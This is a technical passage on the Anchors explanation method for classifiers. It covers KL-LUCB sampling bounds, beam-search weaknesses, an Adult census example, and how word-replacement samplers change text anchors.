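The formula for n above has the arguments of d in the opposite order, but the two orders give similar values when x and y are close. The Chernoff information measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart from samples. If someone has to decide from n samples whether a rule has precision x or y, the larger of the two error probabilities falls at best like exp(−n × d*(x, y)). The Chernoff information is 0.0193 for precisions of 0.97 and 0.87, and 0.0064 for 0.97 and 0.92, so the second pair takes about three times as many samples to tell apart.

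For the single best rule with ε = 0, the expected total number of samples is at most

4α × H* × ln(1/δ) + terms that matter less as δ shrinks

where α must now be greater than 2, and

H* = the minimum over c of Σ 1/d*(μₐ, c)

The sum runs over all K candidates, and c is a value between the best precision and the second best. A rule whose precision is far from c adds little to the sum, and the best two rules add most of it. Kaufmann suspects that c is only an artefact of the proof, and that a similar bound would hold with each inferior rule compared directly to the best one.

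When there is a tolerance, each term of the sum becomes 1/max(d*(μₐ, c), ε²/2). No term can then exceed 2/ε², which is 200 at ε = 0.1, so four candidates contribute at most 800 in total, whatever their precisions. Kaufmann also gives a version of the bound that includes all the smaller terms and holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With the exploration rate from the example, four candidates need at most about 72,000 samples with probability at least 90 per cent, whereas the hand-worked round took 500. The theorem establishes how the number of samples grows and that the tolerance limits it, but its constants are too large for planning how many queries to make.

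### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers a single round. Error probabilities can add up across rounds, so a search of five rounds with δ = 0.05 in each could have up to a 25 per cent chance of at least one round failing. Using δ = 0.01 in each round would bring that limit back to 5 per cent and increase β by only ln 5, or about 1.6.

The tolerance, ε, is a more serious concern. At a threshold of 0.95, all anchors have precisions between 0.95 and 1, a range half as wide as the paper's ε of 0.1. The guarantee therefore allows KL-LUCB to return a rule with precision 0.88 when another candidate is an anchor with precision 0.97. If the search keeps only one rule, it will then reject the returned rule as an anchor and add a predicate to it, missing the shorter anchor. Such a large mistake is unlikely because the algorithm returns the rule with the highest observed precision, but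 the guarantee doesn't exclude it. Ribeiro and colleagues call their values of B, ε and δ reasonable and leave testing how sensitive the method is to them for future work.

Even if every round finds the candidate with the highest precision, the final rule may not be the best anchor. Consider a classifier of five bits that outputs 1 if the first two bits are equal, or if the last three are all 1. The instance is all ones, and D sets each bit by a fair coin flip. Fixing the first two bits gives an anchor with precision 1 and coverage 0.25. A search that adds one bit at a time misses it, because neither of those bits helps without the other:

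| Round | Best candidate | Its precision | Best candidate with the first or second bit | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third bit | 0.625 | First bit | 0.5625 |
| 2 | Third and fourth | 0.75 | First and third | 0.625 |
| 3 | Third, fourth and fifth | 1 | First, third and fourth | 0.75 |

The last three bits are interchangeable, so the search might start with any of them. In each case it ends with a three-bit rule whose coverage is 0.125, half of what was possible. More samples wouldn't help, since the precisions in the table are exact. The search falls short because the best rule at one length doesn't always extend the best rule at the previous length. Keeping several candidates per round makes this failure less likely.

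The bandit step also does not use coverage to choose between candidates. If one candidate has precision 0.99 and coverage 0.05, and another has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.4, KL-LUCB with a small enough tolerance returns the first. Both are anchors at τ = 0.95, but the second is the better solution to the optimisation problem because its coverage is higher.

### What later bandit theory offers

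A lower bound shows how much room there is for improvement. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that any algorithm that is reliable on every problem of this kind needs a certain number of samples on average. Kaufmann (2016), in *The information complexity of best-arm identification*, states the bound for the single best arm, with no tolerance, as

( 1/d(μ₁, μ₂) + Σ 1/d(μₐ, μ₁) ) × ln( 1/(2.4δ) )

where μ₁ is the highest mean, μ₂ is the second highest, and the sum runs over all the inferior arms. The argument behind it is that an algorithm must gather enough evidence to exclude the possibility that an inferior arm is really the best. For precisions of 0.96, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.66 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 107 samples. With ε = 0 and β = 10, KL-LUCB would need about 880 samples for each of the best two rules alone.

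Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule. KL-LUCB waits until two separate confidence intervals no longer overlap, which requires strong evidence about each rule individually. Kaufmann describes a test that instead combines the evidence from both. It declares one rule better than the other when

n × ( d(p₁, m) + d(p₂, m) ) > β

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed shares after n samples of each and m is their average. For precisions of 0.96 and 0.88 and the same β, this takes about 440 samples of each rule instead of 880. Her results for two arms also show that sampling both equally is close to optimal. That supports the way KL-LUCB divides its samples once only two serious contenders remain, but with more than two arms the exact minimum was still unknown.

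*A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) introduces another improvement, lil-KLUCB, which reduces the exploration rate. It was developed to find the funniest of about 5,000 captions submitted each week to a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. "Lil" refers to the law of the iterated logarithm. The confidence bounds in lil-KLUCB widen with the logarithm of log t, whereas those in KL-LUCB widen with log t. Between step 100 and step 10,000, ln(200t²) rises by 9.2, while ln(log₂(2t)) rises by 0.6, and lil-KLUCB multiplies the latter term by a small constant.

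The algorithm also uses a stricter error probability for the leader than for its rivals. As a result, adding candidates increases the number of samples needed from the best arm but not from the others. This difference matters when there are thousands of captions, and much less when there are a dozen predicates. It could matter more in a search that extends ten rules by each of a hundred words, which produces up to 1,000 candidates per round. Mankoff and colleagues analyse finding the single best arm but note that their arguments also work for finding the best several.

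They also show that KL bounds save the most samples when many means are close to 0 or 1, much as in the acceptance test. KL-LUCB already has this advantage, so lil-KLUCB would improve only its logarithmic factors.

All these results treat the arms as independent sources of samples, but candidate rules overlap. A perturbed review that keeps "not", "bad" and "is" satisfies two of the four candidates, so one query could count for both, but only if the review came from the right distribution for each. Draws from D(z|{"not", "bad"}) always contain "bad", so the ones that also keep "is" aren't representative of reviews that satisfy {"not", "is"}.

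Sampling from the shared parent rule {"not"} solves this problem. Among draws from D(z|{"not"}), those that keep "is" follow D(z|{"not", "is"}) exactly, and the same holds for the other three words. The default text sampler keeps each free word half the time, so 100 queries give about 50 samples for each candidate. The first step of the worked example would then need about 100 queries instead of 200, and with twenty candidates it would need about 100 instead of 1,000. The confidence guarantee would still hold, because adding up error probabilities doesn't require the arms to be independent.

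Shared sampling saves fewer queries when a predicate is rare. If an applicant's occupation appears in 5 per cent of perturbed records, 100 shared queries give only about five samples for the rule that requires it. Shared sampling also can't concentrate on the two closest contenders, so it works best for the first round of sampling across all the candidates, with separate sampling afterwards.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the 2013 version of KL-LUCB, and Alibi's search also uses KL-LUCB. Replacing it with a later algorithm would change how many queries a round takes but not the precision of each candidate, which depends only on the classifier and the perturbation distribution.

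## Searching for a rule near a decision boundary: an income prediction from the Adult dataset

The Adult dataset contains American census records, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some predictions have short anchors. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the anchor needs only two conditions: the person has never married, and has no capital gain or loss. They also include a much harder case.

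The instance is a white American man aged 29 to 37. He is a husband and a high-school graduate, and he has a blue-collar job with a private employer. He works at most 40 hours a week and has no capital gain and a low capital loss. The classifier predicts that he earns over 50,000 dollars, with a probability of 0.57. The anchor fixes nine of his record's 12 features: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age band, sex, education and occupation. Only his type of employer, capital gain and weekly hours can vary.

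Three of the nine conditions are that the person is a husband, married and male. A husband is already married and male, but the search may need all three conditions to exclude combinations that hardly occur in real data. The perturbation fixes the features in the rule and takes the others from another person's record, so if the rule fixes only "husband", the rest may come from an unmarried woman.

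Leaving capital gain and weekly hours free also makes sense. For someone with no capital gain who works at most 40 hours a week, most replacement values will be the same or suggest a higher income. Fixing these features would probably exclude perturbed records that get the same prediction as he does.

### Why a prediction near the boundary needs a long rule

Precision depends on the predicted label, not the probability. A change that lowers this man's probability from 0.57 to 0.49 counts as a mismatch, just as a drop to 0.01 would. For someone with a probability of 0.99, it usually takes several unfavourable changes to change the label.

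A simplified model shows how distance from the decision boundary affects the length of a rule. Suppose a record has twelve yes-or-no facts, all favourable. In a perturbed copy, each fact that the rule leaves free becomes unfavourable with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The classifier keeps its prediction as long as the number of unfavourable facts does not exceed a limit. For each limit, the table shows the shortest rule that reaches a precision of 0.95.

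| Unfavourable facts tolerated | Conditions needed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.973 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.967 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.967 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.981 | 1 |

At a limit of zero, leaving even one fact free lowers the precision to 0.8, so the rule has to fix all twelve. At a limit of five, the prediction is safe without any conditions. Each condition multiplies the coverage by 0.8 here, and coverage falls faster when the conditions hold for fewer people. A rule with nine independent conditions that each hold for 60 per cent of people would cover only 1 per cent.

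The man's rule is long because many of his features could each change the prediction. If a single feature had a large effect on the probability and the others barely mattered, fixing that feature might be enough, even with a probability near 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues add that predictions of very rare classes can also need long rules, since most perturbed inputs get a different label.

Goerke and Lang report a similar pattern for a model that classifies days by whether bicycle rentals are above or below their trend. Anchors are short for days that the model classifies confidently and longer for less clear-cut days. However, for the less clear-cut days, their code raises the threshold from 0.9 to 1 and omits the wide bands used for numerical features. Either change could lengthen the rules, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary.

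Near a boundary, even the full list of conditions may not reach the precision threshold. The man's age condition is a band of several years, and the classifier may treat a 29-year-old differently from a 37-year-old. Seldon's *anchor tabular*, the reference page for Alibi's tabular explainer, warns that such bands can make the required precision unattainable. Narrower bands can help, but they also lower coverage.

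Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the nine-condition anchor reveals little about the model except that the man is close to its decision boundary. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here because its weights indicate which features push the prediction up or down. A reader could still wrongly apply those weights to other people.

### Greedy search

The greedy search adds one condition per round to a single rule. For the man in the example, it has 12 candidates in the first round, such as "married" and "male", and 11 in the second.

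The search keeps its first condition in every later rule, so if it starts with "married", it can never return any of the 2,048 rules without that condition, which are half of all possible rules. It also stops at the first anchor it finds, without checking whether another has more coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the beam search to address both problems.

### Beam search

A beam search keeps several rules after each round. The number it keeps is the beam width, B. The search also remembers the accepted rule with the most coverage so far. Each round has four steps:

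1. Add each unused condition to each of the kept rules. Remove duplicates and any candidate whose coverage isn't greater than that of the best accepted rule.
2. If no candidates remain, stop and return the best accepted rule.
3. Otherwise, use KL-LUCB to keep the B candidates with the highest precision.
4. Run the acceptance test on these B rules. If any that pass have more coverage than the best accepted rule, the one with the most coverage replaces it.

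Unlike the greedy search, this search continues after it finds an anchor, because a longer rule can have more coverage than a shorter one if its conditions are common. Suppose the search accepts a rule with coverage 0.2 in the second round, and another rule has coverage 0.3 but isn't precise enough. Adding a condition that holds for 80 per cent of the inputs covered by the second rule gives a candidate with coverage 0.24. If this candidate passes the test, it replaces the shorter anchor.

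### How many rules the search examines

Each of the 12 conditions can be in a rule or not, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible rules, including the empty one. The table shows how many of them each search can examine if it runs for nine rounds.

| Round | Greedy search | Beam search with B = 10, at most | All rules of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 65 | 66 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 220 |
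| 4 | 9 | 90 | 495 |
| 5 | 8 | 80 | 792 |
| 6 | 7 | 70 | 924 |
| 7 | 6 | 60 | 792 |
| 8 | 5 | 50 | 495 |
| 9 | 4 | 40 | 220 |
| Total | 72 | 567 | 4,016 |

In the second round, the beam search extends each of ten rules with one of 11 unused conditions, which gives 110 combinations. Many are duplicates, because "married" plus "male" is the same rule as "male" plus "married". Only 65 different pairs are possible, since the pair of two dropped conditions can't appear. From the third round on, the table gives an upper limit of ten times the number of unused conditions, and duplicates and pruning usually bring the actual number below it.

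Goerke and Lang describe how the work grows with the number of features. The search has at most one round per feature, and each round has at most B candidates per feature, so the total number of candidates is at most B times the square of the number of features. With B fixed, doubling the number of features can quadruple the number of candidates.

Ribeiro and colleagues used the beam search for all their examples, so it also produced the nine-condition anchor. The man may still have a shorter anchor, because the search runs the acceptance test on at most ten rules per round, or 80 of the 3,796 rules with one to eight conditions.

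With 12 features, we could check every rule. If we divide an error probability of 0.05 among all 4,096 rules, each needs at least 221 matches to pass. A first batch of 221 samples for every rule would take about 905,000 queries. That is practical for a fast classifier on a local machine, but checking every rule would be impractical for records with many more features.

### Why pruning by coverage is safe

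The search can discard candidates with low coverage because adding conditions to a rule never increases its coverage. If a candidate covers no more than the best accepted rule, the same is true of every longer rule built from it. None of them could replace the accepted rule, so the search doesn't need to query the model to evaluate them.

Pruning can also improve the result. It happens before KL-LUCB selects the best B candidates, so a low-coverage rule that can't be the final anchor doesn't take up a place in the beam.

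The argument assumes that the coverage figures are consistent with each other. Seldon ensures this by drawing one set of samples, 10,000 by default, and recording which of them satisfy each condition. The samples that satisfy a longer rule are those that satisfy both the shorter rule and the added condition, so adding a condition can't increase the estimated coverage. If the software drew new samples for each rule, random error could make a longer rule appear to cover more than the shorter one it came from.

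A very narrow rule may match none of these samples, which makes its estimated coverage zero. For a rule that covers one input in 20,000, the chance of this is 61 per cent. Alibi sets the best coverage to −1 at the start, so it can still accept such a rule. It then discards any other candidate whose estimate is also zero, even if that candidate's true coverage is ten times as high. This is most likely to matter for the long rules needed to explain predictions near a boundary.

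The search can't discard rules with low precision in the same way. Adding a condition can raise or lower precision, so a rule with low precision may be part of a longer one with high precision.

### When narrow rules crowd out a broad one

The beam search compares rules by coverage only after it has selected them by precision. This means it can discard the best anchor without ever testing it. Suppose that one round has 11 candidates, all of them anchors at a threshold of 0.95:

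| Candidates | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten narrow rules | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| One broad rule | 0.96 | 0.30 |

With B = 10 and accurate estimates, the search keeps the ten narrow rules and drops the broad one. It accepts a narrow rule, and the best coverage so far becomes 0.06. In the next round, every candidate extends a narrow rule and so covers at most 0.06 of the inputs. Pruning removes them all, which leaves no chance to correct the earlier mistake of dropping the broad rule. The search ends and returns a rule with a fifth of the coverage it could have achieved.

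In practice, the search might keep the broad rule because of sampling error. The difference in precision is only 0.03, and with a tolerance of 0.1, KL-LUCB doesn't have to rank such close candidates correctly. More samples would make the ranking more accurate, so the search would be more likely to discard the broad rule.

A wider beam would help in this example, since B = 11 keeps all the candidates. The search could also run the acceptance test on every candidate with an observed precision above the threshold before dropping any. This would take more queries but match the stated objective better, because precision beyond the threshold has no value in the optimisation problem.

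### When conditions matter only together

The search also works poorly when a condition is useful only in combination with another. The standard example is exclusive or, where the output depends on whether two bits differ. Suppose a classifier receives twelve bits and outputs 1 if the first two are equal, ignoring the other ten. The instance is all ones, and D sets each bit by a fair coin flip.

Fixing both of the first two bits gives a rule with precision 1 and coverage 0.25. Fixing only one of them gives a precision of 0.5, the same as the empty rule or fixing any one of the ten irrelevant bits. The first round therefore doesn't show which bits matter, and the search has to choose at random.

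A greedy search has a one-in-six chance of starting with one of the two relevant bits. If it does, it finds the other in the next round and returns the ideal rule. Otherwise it keeps adding bits at random until it picks a relevant one. The rule it returns contains 3.3 irrelevant conditions on average, and each of them halves the coverage. They also mislead the reader, who can't tell that the classifier ignores them.

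A beam of ten does much better here. It finds the pair in the second round unless the two bits it drops in the first round are the relevant ones, which has a probability of one in 66. But if there are 100 bits, the same beam drops both relevant bits in the first round 81 per cent of the time.

Interactions among three bits are even harder to find. Suppose the output depends on whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Then no single bit or pair of bits helps predict the output. With twelve bits and a beam of ten, the search keeps ten of about 65 equally uninformative pairs after the second round. The third round can complete the rule only if at least one of those ten pairs contains two relevant bits, which has about a 40 per cent chance of happening.

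Ties like these also take many queries. With an exploration rate of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, KL-LUCB needs about 2,000 samples per rule when two rules both have a precision of 0.5, compared with about 250 when both have a precision of 0.97. Explaining a prediction near a boundary can also take many samples in the early rounds, when no short rule has a high precision.

In the previous section's five-bit example, the first two bits together form the best anchor, but each of the other three has higher precision alone than either of them. So if the estimates are exact, a beam of three misses the pair, just as the greedy search does. A beam of four also keeps one of the first two bits, so it finds the pair in the second round and doubles the coverage.

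### Beam widths in practice

Ribeiro and colleagues set B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 without analysing how much these choices affect the results. Current software often uses a much narrower beam. Seldon's explainer for tables defaults to a beam width of 1, which makes the search greedy, and so does its explainer for text (*anchor text*). According to Seldon's documentation for both, a wider beam can find a better anchor but takes more computation. Goerke and Lang use widths of 1 and 2 in their R examples.

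Alibi also has a setting, "stop_on_first", that ends the search after the first round in which a rule passes the acceptance test. It is off by default for tables and on for text. With a beam of one, the setting doesn't change the result. Once the only kept rule passes, every candidate in the next round extends it, and pruning removes these candidates because they can't have more coverage than it has.

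The setting matters when a user widens the beam. For tables, the algorithm then keeps searching for a longer rule with more coverage, but for text it still stops after the first successful round and returns that round's accepted rule with the most coverage. To run the full beam search on text, a user has to change both this setting and the beam width.

Users can also limit the number of conditions. This keeps explanations readable, but a prediction near a boundary may have no anchor within the limit. If the man's shortest anchor has nine conditions, the search would fail with a limit of five.

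*FasterRisk* (2022) presents a method for learning simple risk scores that also uses a beam. The paper compares beam widths of 5, 10 and 15 on nine datasets, including Adult, and finds that the performance curves largely overlap. This suggests that the exact width may not matter much once the beam is moderately wide. The result gives little support to Alibi's default, though, because the comparison doesn't include a width of 1, and because a risk score is fitted to a whole dataset while an anchor is a rule for one prediction.

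Chiu, Le Ny and David (2023) changed the search itself, combining anchors with Monte Carlo tree search in *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems Using Anchors and Monte Carlo Tree Search*. This method builds a tree of possible choices and explores the more promising branches most often, while still trying some of the others. It can score an early choice by the results further down the branch, which could help with conditions that matter only together.

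Chiu and colleagues use tree search to explain decisions based on signals that change over time. They write their rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language that can express properties such as a signal staying above a given level for a given period. They test the method in simulations of a control system and of a neural network that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. These tests show that tree search can work with a much richer set of conditions, but not whether it would find broader rules than a beam search on a table like Adult.

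*MAnchors* (2025) keeps the goal of maximising coverage and speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations.

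## Explaining reviews and photographs: how the replacement of removed parts changes the rule

Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review positive only if the words "very" and "good" both occur in it. It labels "Food is very good!" positive, and the anchor is {"very", "good"}, which matches the classifier's rule. Lopardo and colleagues prove that the anchor shrinks to {"good"} once the review contains "very" at least five times, although the classifier still requires both words.

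The cause is the default sampler, which replaces each word outside the rule by the token "UNK" (for "unknown") with probability one half. It treats each occurrence of a word separately. For this classifier, replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it.

Under the rule {"good"}, the word "good" always stays, so the prediction changes only if every "very" disappears. With m occurrences of "very", that has probability 2^(−m), so

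prec({"good"}) = 1 − 2^(−m)

The precision of {"good"} is 0.9375 at m = 4, just below the usual threshold of 0.95, and 0.969 at m = 5. The rule {"very", "good"} has precision 1 for every m, but the default search for text looks for the shortest anchor, so it returns {"good"} once that rule reaches the threshold. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released software 100 times each on a review with four occurrences of "very" and one with five. With five, most anchors no longer included "very", though the results varied somewhat because of sampling error and the approximate search.

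The rule {"good"} is correct for perturbed copies of the original review because nearly all of them still contain a "very", but its precision doesn't carry over to other texts. Someone who receives this explanation might wrongly conclude that the classifier labels any review containing "good" positive, when it labels "The food is good" negative.

LIME avoids this problem by removing all occurrences of a word together. If Anchors did the same, {"good"} would have a precision of 0.5 no matter how often "very" occurred, and the anchor would always contain both words.

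The same reasoning applies to classifiers that require more than two words. The precision of a rule is then the product of 1 − 2^(−m) over the required words that the rule leaves out. If three required words occur six times, five times and once, a rule with only the last word has precision 0.954 and qualifies. If they occur five times, five times and once, the same rule has precision 0.938 and fails, so the anchor must also include either of the repeated words.

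### The threshold and the replacement probability

The number five depends on two settings, neither of which belongs to the classifier. If the sampler replaces each free word with probability r, the rule {"good"} qualifies when

1 − r^m ≥ τ

The table shows how often "very" must occur before it leaves the anchor.

| Replacement probability | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
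| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

For a review with four occurrences, the default settings give {"very", "good"}. Lowering only the threshold, from 0.95 to 0.90, gives {"good"}, and so does lowering only the replacement probability, to 0.3. A user who sees only the rule can't tell which settings produced it.

How strict a threshold is therefore depends on the replacement probability. At τ = 0.99 with a replacement probability of 0.3, "very" drops out of the anchor at four occurrences, earlier than it does at τ = 0.95 with the default probability. Users of Seldon's Alibi can change the replacement probability with the "sample_proba" parameter, which is 0.5 in the documentation's examples.

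### What an exhaustive search would return

The proof about "very" and "good" concerns an idealised version of Anchors. It checks every non-empty set of words in the document, keeps those that reach the threshold, and selects the shortest. If several are equally short, it takes the one with the highest precision and breaks any remaining tie at random. Lopardo and colleagues also assume that the classifier gives one of two labels and works from TF-IDF values, which combine how often a word occurs in the document with how rare it is in a corpus. Because TF-IDF ignores word order and gives "UNK" no weight as long as that token doesn't occur in the corpus, replacing a word with "UNK" amounts to deleting it.

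For each free word, the sampler's code draws the number of copies that will lose it, then chooses those copies at random. This is equivalent to the independent coin flips described earlier, so a rule fixing k words has coverage 2^(−k) under this distribution, and the shortest anchor has the highest coverage. In a corpus of real reviews, some words are much more common than others, so a shorter anchor can have lower coverage than a longer one.

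Their result that small estimation errors don't change the chosen anchor also sets conditions on the precisions. At τ = 0.95, the anchor must have a precision of at least 0.9875, and any other anchor of the same length at most 0.9625. The threshold must also rise by the size of the largest error, since otherwise the method could accept a shorter rule whose precision is just below it. The "very good" review meets these conditions at four occurrences, where the anchor has precision 1, and again from seven onwards. At five and six, {"good"} has a precision of 0.969 and 0.984 respectively, so the result doesn't cover it. Lopardo and colleagues note that the first condition isn't strictly necessary, but near the breakpoint an estimation error can easily change the rule.

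If the classifier ignores a word, fixing that word doesn't change a rule's precision, so removing it gives a shorter rule of equal precision. An exhaustive search with exact precisions therefore never returns a rule containing such a word, but the released software can. Lopardo and colleagues set the coefficient of the word "indie" to zero in a logistic model and explained the same review 100 times. Four of the ten most frequent anchors contained "indie". They attribute this to the search procedure, which can keep an irrelevant condition, as in the exclusive-or example.

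To see how far the idealised version differs from the software, they compared the two versions' anchors using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two anchors share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two three-word anchors that share two words have a similarity of 2/4, or 0.5. The idealised version used estimated precisions in this comparison.

| Model | Restaurant reviews | Yelp reviews |
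|---|---|---|
| Word-presence rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic model | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Perceptron | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The agreement is weaker for the Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, than for the restaurant reviews, which average 11. The theory matches the software's behavior well for short texts and simple classifiers, but less closely for long texts.

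### Which words a linear model's anchor contains

A linear classifier adds up a score and labels the review positive if the score is above zero. Let λⱼ be the coefficient of word j and vⱼ its inverse document frequency, which is

vⱼ = ln( (N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1) ) + 1

for a corpus of N documents, Nⱼ of which contain the word. Each occurrence of the word adds λⱼvⱼ to the score. If the word occurs mⱼ times and the rule fixes aⱼ of those occurrences, the score of a perturbed copy has

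mean = λ₀ + ½ Σ λⱼvⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)

variance = ¼ Σ (λⱼvⱼ)²(mⱼ − aⱼ)

where λ₀ is the intercept. In a long document with many words of similar weight, the score is close to normally distributed, so the precision is approximately Φ(mean/√variance), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Fixing one more occurrence of word j raises the mean by ½λⱼvⱼ and lowers the variance by ¼(λⱼvⱼ)². For words that favour the prediction, both changes raise the precision, and they are largest for the word with the largest λⱼvⱼ. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under this approximation and a condition on the intercept, the anchor includes words in decreasing order of λⱼvⱼ until its precision reaches the threshold, and never includes a word that counts against the prediction.

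The word with the largest coefficient doesn't always come first in the anchor. In a corpus of 999 reviews, suppose that 99 contain "great" and nine contain "superb". Their inverse document frequencies are 3.30 and 5.61. If "great" has a coefficient of 1 and "superb" has 0.7, multiplying each coefficient by the word's inverse document frequency gives 3.30 and 3.92, so the anchor starts with "superb".

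Repetition also affects a linear model differently from the classifier in the "very good" example. That classifier needs only one "very", so if one is removed, another can take its place. In a linear model, every occurrence adds to the score, and fixing one contributes λⱼvⱼ however many others there are. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on how often a word occurs.

The proof bounds the error of the normal approximation by a constant of about 7.15, divided by the square root of the number of distinct words and multiplied by further factors of at least 1. Even if those factors all equalled 1, a document would need more than 500,000 distinct words to bring the bound below 0.01, so the bound is too loose to show that the approximation is accurate for an actual review. The evidence for the approximation comes from simulations, in which Lopardo and colleagues found a good fit even for short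 documents, provided the rule fixed no more than half the words.

They then tested the ranking on trained models. They ran the default software ten times on each positively classified document and compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. Neural networks aren't linear, so for these they replaced λⱼ with the partial derivative of the network's output with respect to word j, which treats the network as roughly linear near the review. Each cell in the table gives the average Jaccard similarity for all the documents, then for those the model gave a probability below 0.85, then for those below 0.75. A dash means they reported no figure.

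| Model | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.69 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.35 / 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.45 / 0.59 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 / 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.52 / 0.68 |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.79 / 0.81 |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 / – / – | 0.60 / 0.81 / – | 0.63 / 0.69 / 0.74 |

The ranking predicts anchors for uncertain documents fairly well. A similarity of 0.8 means sharing eight words out of nine, or a mix of perfect and partial matches. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that someone with access to a network's derivatives could use them to guess the anchor without a search. The guess would still have to pass the acceptance test.

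The prediction is much less reliable for documents that the models classify confidently. On the full set of Yelp reviews, the logistic model's anchors have a similarity of only 0.35 to the top-ranked words.

### Why easy predictions have nearly arbitrary anchors

A confident prediction usually has many anchors of the same length. Suppose a review contains ten words of praise, and the classifier labels it positive as long as at least three remain. With no word fixed, at least three remain with probability 0.945, slightly below the required precision. Fixing any one of the ten raises the precision to 0.980. The review has ten one-word anchors with identical precision and coverage, so two runs that select one at random will agree one time in ten.

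In a real model, the ten words would have slightly different weights, and an exhaustive search with exact precisions would pick the strongest. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, point out that the released software selects at random when several anchors qualify and isn't designed to return the best one. A reader who sees only "great" therefore doesn't learn that "excellent" or "friendly" might have done just as well.

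Uncertain predictions leave fewer options. If the classifier needed eight of the ten words, the shortest anchor would have to fix eight words. Any two of the 45 possible rules would share at least six words, so their similarity would be at least 0.6. Part of the rise in the table could therefore come from longer anchors, which overlap more even when the search chooses words at random. This may matter for the restaurant reviews, which are short. It can't explain the rise for Yelp, since two random sets of five words from a 133-word review have an expected similarity of about 0.02.

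The instability doesn't affect every document. With a ten-layer network, Lopardo and colleagues found that the similarity did not vary over ten runs for half the restaurant reviews. Repeating the search a few times is a simple way to find out whether a rule has equally valid alternatives.

### Three ways to replace a word

Most users don't run the similar-word sampler described in the 2018 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues measure similarity using word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how words are used, and the most similar words are the most likely replacements. The resulting sentences are coherent and have the same length as the original. Lopardo and colleagues report that the official release doesn't include this option. The release replaces removed words with "UNK" by default and offers BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from their context, as an alternative. Alibi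 supports all three methods.

The choice of replacement can reverse which classifier appears to depend on a word. Suppose the sampler replaces each adjective in the review "A good, funny book" with probability one half. When it draws similar words, 92 per cent of them are other words of praise and 8 per cent are criticism, such as "bad". The table shows the shortest anchor at τ = 0.95 for two simple classifiers, with its precision in brackets.

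| The classifier says positive if the review has | "UNK" token | Similar words |
|---|---|---|
| At least one word of praise | {"good"} or {"funny"} (1.00) | Empty rule (0.998) |
| No word of criticism | Empty rule (1.00) | {"good"} or {"funny"} (0.96) |

Replacing words with the token only removes them, so it never shows what happens when a harmful word appears, and the second classifier seems to label everything positive. Replacing them with similar words rarely removes all the praise, so it doesn't show that the first classifier depends on praise. Each sampler's results are accurate for its own distribution, but neither sampler reveals both dependencies.

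BERT generates replacements that fit the rest of the sentence, which weakens the guarantee above that words the classifier ignores stay out of the anchor. The proof requires the sampler to treat words independently, but with a language model, keeping one word can change what fills the other gaps. An anchor could then need a word that the classifier ignores, because keeping it makes the replacements more likely to produce text with the same label.

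Seldon's implementation has further settings that affect the distribution. The language model can fill all the gaps at once or one at a time. Filling them one at a time lets each new word depend on the previous ones, but takes much more computation. To save time, a user can also set the implementation to prepare only ten patterns of gaps for every 100 samples. According to the documentation, this reduces diversity. Ten samples then share each pattern, so the samples are no longer independent, which violates an assumption behind the confidence bounds in the acceptance test.

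Users can also list words that the sampler must never change. Every perturbed copy then contains these words, just as if they were in the rule, but the explanation doesn't show them. If "not" is on the list, the anchor for "This movie is not bad" could be {"bad"} alone.

Lopardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with BERT, instead of "UNK", replacing the removed words, using a three-layer network and 50 restaurant reviews. The anchors again resembled the top-ranked words, with a similarity of 0.83. The search took ten times as long and produced longer anchors, possibly because BERT adds words that push the prediction the other way, whereas "UNK" only removes evidence. The result suggests that their findings don't depend entirely on the "UNK" token, but it covers only one small network and one set of short reviews.

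### The case for and against unrealistic inputs

A review in which half the words are "UNK" is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output on it may reflect accidents of training rather than what it learned about reviews, so a precision estimated from such outputs may be a poor guide to precision on real reviews. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue for keeping perturbed inputs within the model's training distribution. They appeal to "social alignment", the idea that an explanation should mean what people naturally take it to mean. A reader of {"not", "bad"} probably imagines other film reviews with those words, not strings of unknown tokens.

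The severity of the problem depends on the model. For the TF-IDF classifiers above, "UNK" has no weight, so the perturbed text is equivalent to a shorter review. A neural network that processes whole sentences may have its own representation of the token and respond to it in unintended ways.

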